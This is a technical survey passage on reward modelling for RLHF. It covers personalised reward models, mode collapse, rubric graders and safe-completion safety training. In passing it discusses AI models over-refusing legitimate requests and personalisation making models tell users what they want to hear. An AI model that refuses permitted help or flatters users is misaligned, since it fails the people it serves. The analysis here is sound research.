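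### Inferring what one user wants

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the score depend on the user in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Their method, VPL, describes each user by a latent variable *z*, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly.

1. An encoder reads several comparisons by one person and produces a bell-curve distribution *q* over the values of *z* that might describe them.
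2. The algorithm draws a *z* from that distribution, and the reward model scores each response using both the text and *z*.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together so that they predict the person's choices.
4. A new user judges a few pairs, the encoder estimates their *z*, and the reward model uses it from then on.

For a user *h* with comparisons *D*_h, training maximises the average of

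$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z)-r(x,y_r,z)\big)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, weighted by κ, keeps each user's distribution close to a standard bell curve *p*, which discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. In the 60/40 case, someone who has preferred clarifying questions on other prompts should get a *z* that ranks B first.

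Comparisons don't fix the scale of each user's scores, so one user's scores could be ten times as large as another's and dominate the training of a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace a response's raw score with its average predicted chance of beating other responses, which always lies between 0 and 1.

They tested VPL on simulated users. In one dataset, two kinds of user agree on their favourite and least favourite pets but disagree about the two in between. In the others, built from UltraFeedback, each kind of user cares about a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the percentage of choices that the reward models predicted correctly. These models were based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

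| Simulated users | Single score | Score levels or mean and variance | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds, pets they disagree about | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two kinds, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four kinds, UltraFeedback | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The researchers had removed the UltraFeedback comparisons on which all the users agreed, so the single score was bound to do badly. The results show that VPL can separate groups when the data contain little except their disagreements.

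VPL can fail altogether with less favourable data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model often learned to ignore *z*, a fault known as posterior collapse. The model can already predict most choices from the text of the responses, and an uninformative *z* reduces the penalty to zero. With four kinds of user, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength they tried on two Llama 3 models, and its accuracy was about 57 per cent, the same as for a single score.

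To check for this fault, one can reverse every choice a user made, so that the loser of each pair becomes the winner, and run the encoder again. If *z* barely changes, it contains nothing about that user's preferences. Kim and Kim turned this check into a training rule that pushes the average *z* for the reversed choices towards the opposite sign. Together with two changes to the model, the rule prevented collapse and raised accuracy to about 62 per cent. But with two kinds of user, the improvement over a single score was only about one point. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a more basic failure, in which VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated control tasks.

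VPL also needs a user's judgments on several pairs of responses to infer their *z*. Someone in an emergency won't provide these before asking for help, so the method has to fall back on a *z* for users in general.

### Mixtures of reward models

A mixture model sorts labellers into a few groups instead of giving each one a *z*. The expectation-maximisation procedure described earlier for demonstrations also works for comparisons. Suppose the two groups in the 60/40 case follow their own rankings 90 per cent of the time. A labeller who chooses B over A once belongs to the minority with probability 0.86, and one who does so three times on similar prompts belongs to it with probability 0.998.

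*MiCRo* (2025) learns several scoring functions on top of one frozen reward model and weights them by context, whereas the earlier MaxMin-RLHF uses fixed weights. Context-dependent weights suit cases like the cleaning question, where the same person might want a full list on a quiet afternoon and a single rule in an emergency.

Training a separate model for each group leaves open how to answer a user whose group is unknown. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) trains one policy per group, then combines them to minimise the worst group's regret, the value it loses compared with its own best policy. In the 60/40 case, the minority loses a full point if the answer is always A. If C, the second choice, is worth 0.9 to everyone, each group loses only 0.1 when the answer is always C. If C is worth 0.1, the best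 solution is to answer A and B half the time each, and each group loses 0.5.

On opinion polls from four countries, this approach reduced the worst group's regret from 3.18 with ordinary DPO to 1.73. On a dataset of simulated personalities, the worst group's regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44.

### Two options or three

These methods can find hidden groups only if the data contain evidence of them. The next table shows two populations that give the same answers to every pairwise question about the cleaning responses.

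| Population | Winner's share, every pair | A chosen from all three | B chosen | C chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rank A, C, B and 40% rank B, C, A | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 20% rank A, C, B and 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 47% | 27% | 27% |

Always answering A fails two people in five in the first population and nobody in the second. If each person makes only one pairwise choice, the developer can't tell which population they have, even with unlimited labellers. They can tell if each person sees all three responses at once.

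Chidambaram and colleagues prove the general version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Their counterexample for pairs is a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, so every comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. For choices among three or more, they rely on an earlier economics theorem that one choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of weights. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the responses vary sufficiently in their features and that what people see is unrelated to what they prefer.

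They tested this on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, using one choice from each simulated person. Three-way choices raised the mixture's accuracy for the two opposites from 51.5 and 55.0 per cent to 58.4 per cent each, but lowered it for the third from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent. Training with the true group labels and plenty of data gave 71 to 77 per cent, so most of the gap remained. Part of the gain may come from the fact that a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

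Pairwise comparisons can work if each person judges enough of them. The proof requires each person to make at least as many sufficiently different comparisons as the reward has features, which is impractical for a large network. It is easy for three known modes, because one labeller can compare all three pairs, provided the dataset records who made each choice.

When a developer fits one score to three-way or four-way choices, a mode that most people prefer can score lower because its responses split the vote. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a question about whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Each choice set had one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three fuller answers from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators preferred the fuller answers, the reward model gave the short one a higher score. Suppose 60 per cent of people want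 a list of hazards and 40 per cent want a short rule. If they choose among three similar lists and one rule, each list gets 20 per cent of the choices and the rule gets 40. The standard model then scores the rule ln 2, or 0.69 points, above each list. Developers who use larger choice sets should therefore include only one response from each mode.

### The case for one score

On data from real people, a single score has done better than the more elaborate methods. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, assembled a benchmark from 854 users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept prompts that seemed open to personal taste and pairs on which AI judges disagreed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

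| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everybody | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL (a mixture of typical users) | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| GPO (learns from a few examples per group) | 56.7% | 56.5% |

The single-score model had much more training data because it could also use comparisons from people with too little history for personalisation. This made the test uneven, but developers face the same imbalance. The median user in the benchmark supplied only 7 preference pairs on Chatbot Arena and 22 on PRISM. Adding a written description of each user to the single-score model changed its accuracy by at most about one percentage point, within the margin of error.

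Some apparent disagreement also disappears when the prompt contains the relevant facts. A single reward model can prefer C for a user who mentions coughing and A for one who is writing a safety leaflet. Asking labellers to imagine a stated situation may take less work than inferring hidden types afterwards. A single model can also represent true ties with equal scores, once its estimates are good enough. Where people do differ, a developer can improve how a single score combines their preferences. *The Sign Estimator* keeps a single aggregate model but changes how it is fitted, because the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

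The argument for a common standard is strongest on safety. If a group of labellers liked being told that household cleaners are harmless, VPL could learn to identify them and score D highly for them. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation may make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear, and recommend strictly enforced ethical guidelines alongside it. Pooling everyone's votes doesn't guarantee a sound standard, since a majority can like D too. The developer has to write the standard down and have labellers apply it separately from their own taste. A personal score can then choose among the responses that pass, so D is excluded for everyone and a user's history only affects whether they get A, B or C.

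## Testing the reward model on acceptable behaviour it has not seen

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the comparisons and counting how often it scores the preferred response higher. If those comparisons come from the same source as the training data, they leave out the same modes. For example, if the source contains no examples of mode C, two reward models that agree about A, B and D will get the same accuracy, even if one scores C as high as A and the other scores it below D.

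A merely rare mode hardly affects the result either. If one response in 100 belongs to mode C, about 2 per cent of pairs contain one, so a reward model that gets every such pair wrong loses at most two percentage points of accuracy.

Overall figures can also hide poor choices between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference labels for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average, because much of the agreement came from prompts on which all the responses were good or all were poor. Picking the highest-scoring of the four gave only 21 per cent of the improvement of a perfect choice over a random one. Reinforcement learning depends on score differences within a prompt, so a test for missing modes has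 to measure those differences.

### Hiding a mode on purpose

A developer can leave a known mode of acceptable behaviour out of the reward model's training data and then check how the model scores it. This substitutes for testing modes that nobody has thought of, which can't be tested directly.

1. Choose prompts with several known modes. For each prompt, write or generate a good response in every mode, plus a plausible bad response.
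2. Match the good responses for quality and length, so that neither explains a gap in their scores.
3. Train one reward model on comparisons that include every mode and another on the same number of comparisons without the mode under test.
4. Score all the responses with both models. Measure the gap between the modes, how often the hidden mode loses to the bad response, and which mode wins when the reward model picks the best of a set.

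Matching the responses for quality and length is the hardest step. People can rate quality, but their ratings may reflect the bias towards familiar text described earlier, so they need specific questions about accuracy and usefulness. Length is hard to match because brevity is part of what makes C useful. The developer could write a two-line version of A and a slightly longer C, and compare only responses of similar length.

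The test also has to remove the hidden mode, C, from answers to related prompts. If labellers still see short rules with emergency contacts in answers about medicines, the reward model still trains on C. Removing C only from cleaning questions instead tests how well the reward model applies a familiar approach to a new subject, which is easier.

The table gives invented results for 200 household-safety prompts.

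| Measure | Trained on every mode | Trained without C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons, none with C | 78% | 78% |
| Average score of A | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Average score of B | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Average score of C | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Average score of D | 0 | 0 |
| Prompts on which C scores below D | 6% | 17% |
| Best of four, with one response of each kind | A 35%, B 35%, C 29%, D 1% | A 44%, B 44%, C 11%, D 1% |

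Hiding C lowered its score by 0.7 points, but the ordinary accuracy figure did not show the drop. If we treat each mode as a single response with its average score, start from the writers' proportions and set β to 0.1, C would make up about 2 per cent of the trained policy's responses with the first reward model and about one in 57,000 with the second.

A reward model that ranks C below A but reliably above D can still filter out dangerous answers, although training a policy on its scores would nearly eliminate C. One that often ranks C below D isn't safe for filtering or for training. In the invented results, the rise from 6 to 17 per cent has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a test with only 50 prompts could easily miss the rise.

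For the best-of-four measure, each set needs the same number of responses from every mode. Otherwise C would lose simply by being rare.

Equal scores aren't always a good result, because a coarse grader produces many ties. Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores and gave identical ones to 66.5 per cent of the pairs, whereas the reference labels tied on 16.1 per cent. Such a grader could give A and C the same score without detecting that both are good, and it might give D that score too.

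The developer should then repeat the test with A hidden and with B hidden. If every mode loses about 0.7 points when hidden, an unknown mode will probably lose a similar amount. It could well lose more, because the modes nobody thinks of are likely to be the odder ones.

### Benchmarks with more than one right answer

Public benchmarks test finished reward models, so they can't control which modes the training data contained. Some do test how reward models treat several good answers.

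*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. In this part of the benchmark, called Ties, a reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The 21 leading graders listed in the paper scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100.

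Ties is a useful check, but a reward model can pass it and still cause a mode to disappear during training. The invented reward model trained without examples of C would pass on its average scores, because C's lead of 1.1 points over D exceeds the spread of 0.8 among A, B and C. With β at 0.1, that spread is enough to make C disappear. The answers in the rainbow example also differ only in content, whereas A, B and C are different ways of helping.

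*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used more open requests. The researchers had 25 people rate each of 15 responses per prompt, for 50 prompts, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models and four language-model judges. The scores correlated less well with human ratings among responses of similar quality. The researchers conclude that reward models give diverging scores to responses that people like equally. That may be true, but a correlation falls when the ratings cover a narrower range, even if the model scores responses no less accurately. The spread of scores among equally rated responses would be more direct evidence.

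*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids the problem of equally good responses by changing the prompt so that only one response is right. The benchmark has 1,097 items on chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

1. Language models write four responses to one request. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure.
2. Another model reads all four and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response is the best choice.
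3. A model then paraphrases each new prompt twice, which gives twelve prompts per item.

One item concerns the definition of armed robbery. The terse, formal response is right if the user requests a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one is right if the definition is for a community workshop with teenagers. Each of the four responses is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, so a grader that ignores the prompt and always ranks them in the same order scores exactly 25 per cent.

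Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, counting each way of using the same language model as a separate reward model. The table shows four of them. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produced the same ranking.

| Grader | Correct in pairs | Correct among four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an ordinary reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
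| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

The best grader chose the right response 49.27 per cent of the time, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. On safety prompts, the Skywork model reached 53.38 per cent. A grader that is wrong about half the time could often fail to prefer C, even for a user who mentions coughing.

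The results are much weaker evidence about missing modes. Zhou and Li removed nothing from the reward models' training data, which almost certainly included terse and formal responses. The errors may come from the models using details in the prompt poorly. The prompts also state a preference, so they don't test whether A, B and C would score alike when a user only asks what not to mix. A reward model could do well on RMGAP and still score C far below A on that question.

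Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand. If a prompt suits two of the four responses, a sensible choice can count as an error. They also excluded refusals from the safety items, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a grader compares a good refusal with a good answer.

### When reward models mistake style for quality

A reward model can score a mode lower because of its format. A is a structured list and C is a plain sentence or two, so a reward model that favours lists will score A above C whatever the user needs.

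In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues isolated five features of style: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing the first rewrite with the original, because both rewrites contain the incidental changes that rewriting introduces. The hidden-mode test could benefit from the same precaution when a model writes the responses.

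The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and asked three people to judge each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4 per cent of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Across the five features, the exaggerated style correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

Lists were an exception. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, and people preferred it about as often, so the study counts this preference as well calibrated. It could still keep users from getting C, because a format that suits most questions may not suit an emergency. A reward model can therefore match average human preferences without scoring every acceptable mode fairly.

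The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the structured response 65.5 per cent of the time when the other was unstructured. When only one response used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, which is a small imbalance to have produced such a strong preference in the reward models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training comparisons in which a good response beat a rejected one rewritten to exaggerate the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for agreement with the user. The reward models had not favoured those last two features more than people did, so the correction went too far. Penalising length to help C could likewise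 make a reward model underrate A.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) come closer to hiding a mode in *From Lists to Emojis*. They deleted every comparison that contained lists or bold text, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on 200 pairs for each format, with the two versions in a pair differing only in that format. The version with a list won 51 per cent of the time and the version with bold text 57.5 per cent. The reward model was therefore close to neutral about formats absent from this training, at least when the content was the same.

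They then added a few comparisons in which the version with a list always won. When these made up 0.14 per cent of the data, the preference for lists rose to 71.5 per cent, and at 0.7 per cent of the data it reached 77.5 per cent. When comparisons that always favoured bold text made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the preference for bold text rose from 57.5 to 88 per cent. The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent is about 500 comparisons.

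The result is a reason to check small batches of labels for accidental patterns. It also suggests that a few hundred fair comparisons could greatly improve how the reward model scores C, although C may need more because it differs from A in content as well as format.

### Rubrics and written reasoning

A rubric-based grader, unlike an ordinary (scalar) reward model, uses a language model to check a response against written criteria. The score is usually the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. A reasoning grader writes an analysis before giving a verdict. Both could in principle work out what a response does for the user, and so recognise a good one that is unlike anything in the training comparisons.

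Rubrics showed no general advantage over a scalar reward model in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026). The best rubric method averaged 87.2 per cent on three broad benchmarks, and a scalar Skywork model averaged 90.3 per cent. The rubrics were much better at judging whether a response followed precise instructions (81.9 per cent against 64.1), but much worse on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 (72.4 per cent against 96.7). The Skywork model had trained on a dedicated set of safety comparisons, so its lead there reflects the value of relevant data more than a weakness of rubrics.

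Written reasoning has made graders more accurate in some subjects and less accurate in others. For subjective preferences in writing, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 52.7 per cent accuracy for scalar models and 81.8 per cent for graders that reason first. In *LitBench* (2025), which also covers creative writing, reasoning made trained graders less accurate.

Some of the best evidence on unfamiliar data comes from *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), which describes a hybrid, a scalar model that reads a written line of reasoning before it scores a response. It reached 82.8 per cent on RM-Bench and 72.1 per cent on PPE Correctness, two benchmarks outside its training data, and did better than both a plain scalar model and a reasoning grader.

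These figures measure whether a grader can tell a better response from a worse one on new material, but not whether it gives full credit to an unfamiliar but equally good approach. The Ties questions would begin to test this, but *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves them out of its test of rubric graders because they don't fit its evaluation method. On RMGAP, large language models used as graders were no better than the leading scalar model at picking the right response, and their rankings changed far more when the wording changed.

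Rubrics also make coverage depend on the person or model that writes the criteria, rather than on the comparisons. Suppose someone who has only mode A in mind writes five equally weighted criteria for the cleaning question. The response should name the mixture of bleach and ammonia, name the mixture of bleach and acids, explain the danger, give a poison-control contact and avoid false reassurance. A meets four criteria, C meets two and B meets one. B is acceptable, but it meets only one more criterion than D, which is dangerous.

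A better rubric would have two criteria. The response must do at least one of three things (name the main hazards, ask what the user has, or give a safe rule with an emergency contact), and it must not falsely reassure the user. A, B and C would then all get full marks and D would get none.

Narrow criteria seem to be common even in expert rubrics. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined 1,135 criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. A majority of five language-model judges flagged 55.9 per cent of the criteria as misaligned or rigid, a category that includes incorrect assumptions and wrong objectives as well as needlessly strict requirements. The judges agreed poorly about which criteria had each fault, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

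Dixit and Hosseini also split "at least one of the following" criteria into separately scored items. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, because a response that had earned full marks for one option now earned only a fraction. They recommend that benchmark authors write such items separately, but accept that a physician may have meant the options as alternatives. Criteria that cover several behaviour modes need to keep the options as alternatives. If a developer split the first criterion of the better cleaning rubric, A, B and C would each get a third of its points, and a response that squeezed in all three approaches would score highest.

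*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find criteria that exclude a good alternative. For each proposed criterion, a language model writes the best response it can that breaks the criterion but meets all the others. It then edits that response just enough to meet the criterion too. If a judge doesn't prefer the edited version, the method rejects the criterion as unnecessary.

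If a rule requires an answer to name two hazards, the model might write C, which omits them, and adding them might not improve C for somebody in a hurry. Without this check, the rubrics' average accuracy on nine sets of comparisons fell from 79.24 to 76.11 per cent. The check still depends on a model that can produce answers like C and a judge that doesn't automatically prefer the fuller answer.

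Another approach is to try the rubric on several different solutions. On 27 tasks in *RubricCraft* (2026), repairs based on diverse attempts raised the share of required fixes that the rubric covered from 38.5 to 48.6 per cent. Repairs based on a single attempt didn't raise that share. Reviewers checked 19 of the repairs that only diverse attempts had prompted, and judged that 11 improved the rubric, four harmed it and four made no difference.

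Examiners face the same difficulty when a student solves a problem in an unexpected way. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a model marks each solution once with a fixed list of steps and once with a flexible rubric, and the student gets the higher mark, which protects unusual but valid solutions. For safety advice, this method would need a separate veto, because a mistakenly high mark for D under either rubric would become its final mark.

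A rubric that scores all the modes fairly at the start can still fail once a policy trains on it. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy's score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score on the training rubric kept rising to 72 per cent. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison of A, B, C and D during training, using recent bad responses from the policy.

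## Sampling several modes of behaviour for safety training

Developers can choose which responses to test a reward model on, but during training the policy generates the responses it scores. If the policy handles a risky request the same way nearly every time, the reward model rarely scores the alternatives, so training rarely penalises any dangerous responses among them.

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and gives no reason. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, some have just had one, and a few may mean harm. Acceptable responses include declining with a brief explanation, helping in part by naming products to keep apart (A), asking what has happened (B), and referring the user to poison control with one short rule (C). The assistant would fail if it gave practical detail that would help someone cause harm, offered false reassurance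 (D), or flatly refused to help someone who is already coughing.

Safety training needs samples of several acceptable approaches because reinforcement learning compares responses the policy has produced. GRPO, for example, draws a group of responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If the policy declines 90 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups of eight will contain only refusals. The scores in such a group can show which refusal is best, but not whether asking a question would have been better.

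Safety training needs to sample several kinds of failure. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad response's probability only when the model produces that response. Otherwise, the probability falls only if other responses become more likely or the model generalises from a similar failure. Penalising responses that give dangerous detail may therefore do little to reduce responses that give false reassurance, because the two have little in common.

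### From refusing to helping safely

For years, OpenAI trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how this made safety depend on how a request was worded. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the question sounded slightly more suspicious.

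For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with training on three kinds of response. The model answers directly when a request is harmless, gives general guidance without operational detail when the content is restricted, and refuses with a reason and constructive alternatives when it can't safely help even in part. To make the demonstrations, a reasoning model reads the safety policy, chooses one of the three and writes the answer. A second model removes unsafe answers.

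In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores safety, *s*, and another scores helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The final reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A response can earn a high helpfulness score by offering a useful alternative to what the user requested. The scores below are invented to show how the product works for the question about poisonous gas.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
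|---|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous practical detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses and says nothing else | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Names products to keep apart (A) | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Asks what has happened (B) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Gives a short rule and a poison-control contact (C) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with the old method and one with the new. The new method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of the safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

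Part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a plain refusal scores lowest and a useful alternative scores higher. But outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, also preferred the new method. They judged its response more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old method's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old model's.

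The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training, though, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the new method.

The results are good evidence for training on more than compliance and refusal. They don't show that the model can still handle one request in several ways, because each demonstration contains one approach and the tests measure average safety and helpfulness. In the invented table, A scores only 0.06 points above C, but later training can turn that gap into a large difference in how often the model uses each approach.

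### The distribution that training aims for

Earlier examples used the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. To derive it for one prompt, we can treat the probability of each response, π(*y*), as a separate unknown, and add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*y*) to zero gives

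$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

The last two terms are the same for every response, so they only affect the constant *Z* that makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Comparing two responses removes *Z*:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

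If the reference model produces A, B and C 70, 25 and 5 per cent of the time and all three earn the same reward, the last term is zero and the best policy keeps the same split for any β. The objective therefore does not make a rare approach more common, even when the reward model correctly scores it as high as the others.

If A scores 0.1 points above B, the result depends heavily on β.

| β | A's odds against B, equal rewards | A's odds against B, A scores 0.1 higher |
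|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 to 1 | about 62,000 to 1 |

### Is reverse KL to blame?

Researchers often attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) both argue that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises this divergence, which is mode-seeking, so the policy concentrates on part of its target.

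GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the final version of the work on forward and reverse KL described earlier, separate two roles of the penalty. It helps to define the target π\*, and it determines which divergence from that target the training minimises. Substituting the formula for π\* into the objective gives

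$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Maximising *J* minimises a reverse KL divergence whose minimum is zero, and a flexible policy reaches zero only by matching every mode of the target in the right proportion. If the best policy produces A 62,000 times as often as B, it does so because the target does. Li and colleagues' own derivation fits this account. They note that without an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability widely, the target shrinks to the single best response. The policy then has no other mode to cover, whichever divergence the training minimises.

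Switching the penalty to forward KL changes the target instead of making training cover the old one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then has the form

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards still preserve the 70, 25 and 5 per cent split. If B scores 0.1 points below A and C, and β is 0.01, B's share falls to 2.3 per cent. With the usual reverse penalty it falls to one response in 66,000. Forward KL is much gentler in this case, but B still loses nine-tenths of its share.

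Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, argue that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse. They prove correctly that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the best policy, because an exponential is never zero. But this doesn't ensure that a mode remains common enough for a user or a training algorithm to encounter it. A mode with a share of one in 66,000 would satisfy the theorem, yet 10,000 samples would have only a 14 per cent chance of containing it. They also acknowledge that a weak penalty concentrates the policy near the highest-scoring responses.

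### Why equal rewards can still lead to collapse

The formula describes a policy at the best solution, which real training may not reach. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer with either "1" or "2", giving the same reward for both. The best solution keeps the model's original proportions of the two answers, but with ordinary training all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which was more likely at the start.

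Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. Suppose training follows the exact gradient of the average reward and each outcome has its own adjustable score. The ratio between two outcomes' probabilities then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where *a* is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose A, B and C earn 1 and D earns 0, and the policy produces D 10 per cent of the time. The three good answers each have an advantage of 0.1, but the policy produces A more often, so A's probability grows faster than B's.

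The drift slows as D disappears, and it would stop if every outcome earned the same reward. A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference proportions, so Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they say it also holds with this penalty. A weak penalty may still act too slowly to undo the drift before training ends.

Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found a case where the penalty does work. In an artificial task with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both at every positive penalty strength they tested. Self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate what it would say after seeing one of its own correct answers, kept only one. The sampled answer is usually of the common kind and makes similar answers more likely, so the best policy under this method can widen the original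 gap between common and rare answers. A developer who generates safety demonstrations this way could lose a rare approach before any reward model is involved.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the near-disappearance of minority preferences during training. It shows that this can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

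Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. On the Bradley-Terry scale, A then scores 0.41 points above B. If the reference model produces A 2.8 times as often as B and β is 0.1, the best policy produces A about 160 times as often as B. When it produces one of the two, it produces B 0.6 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of people prefer B.

To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. When the bonus has a weight of one, the best policy is proportional to *e*^*r*, so A and B appear in the ratio 60 to 40, regardless of the reference model. This would also give probability to nonsense if applied to every possible string of text, so they restrict the method to responses that resemble natural language. In tests on two models, the method reduced the policy's divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for one and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the other.

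Matching labellers' preferences is a reasonable aim for drinks or travel tips but a poor one for safety. If labellers like responses A, B and C equally, and prefer each of them to the dangerous response D nine times out of ten, a policy that matches their preferences gives D 3.6 per cent of the time. Safety training needs to spread probability over the acceptable responses and keep it away from the unacceptable ones.

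### Giving every acceptable response the same target

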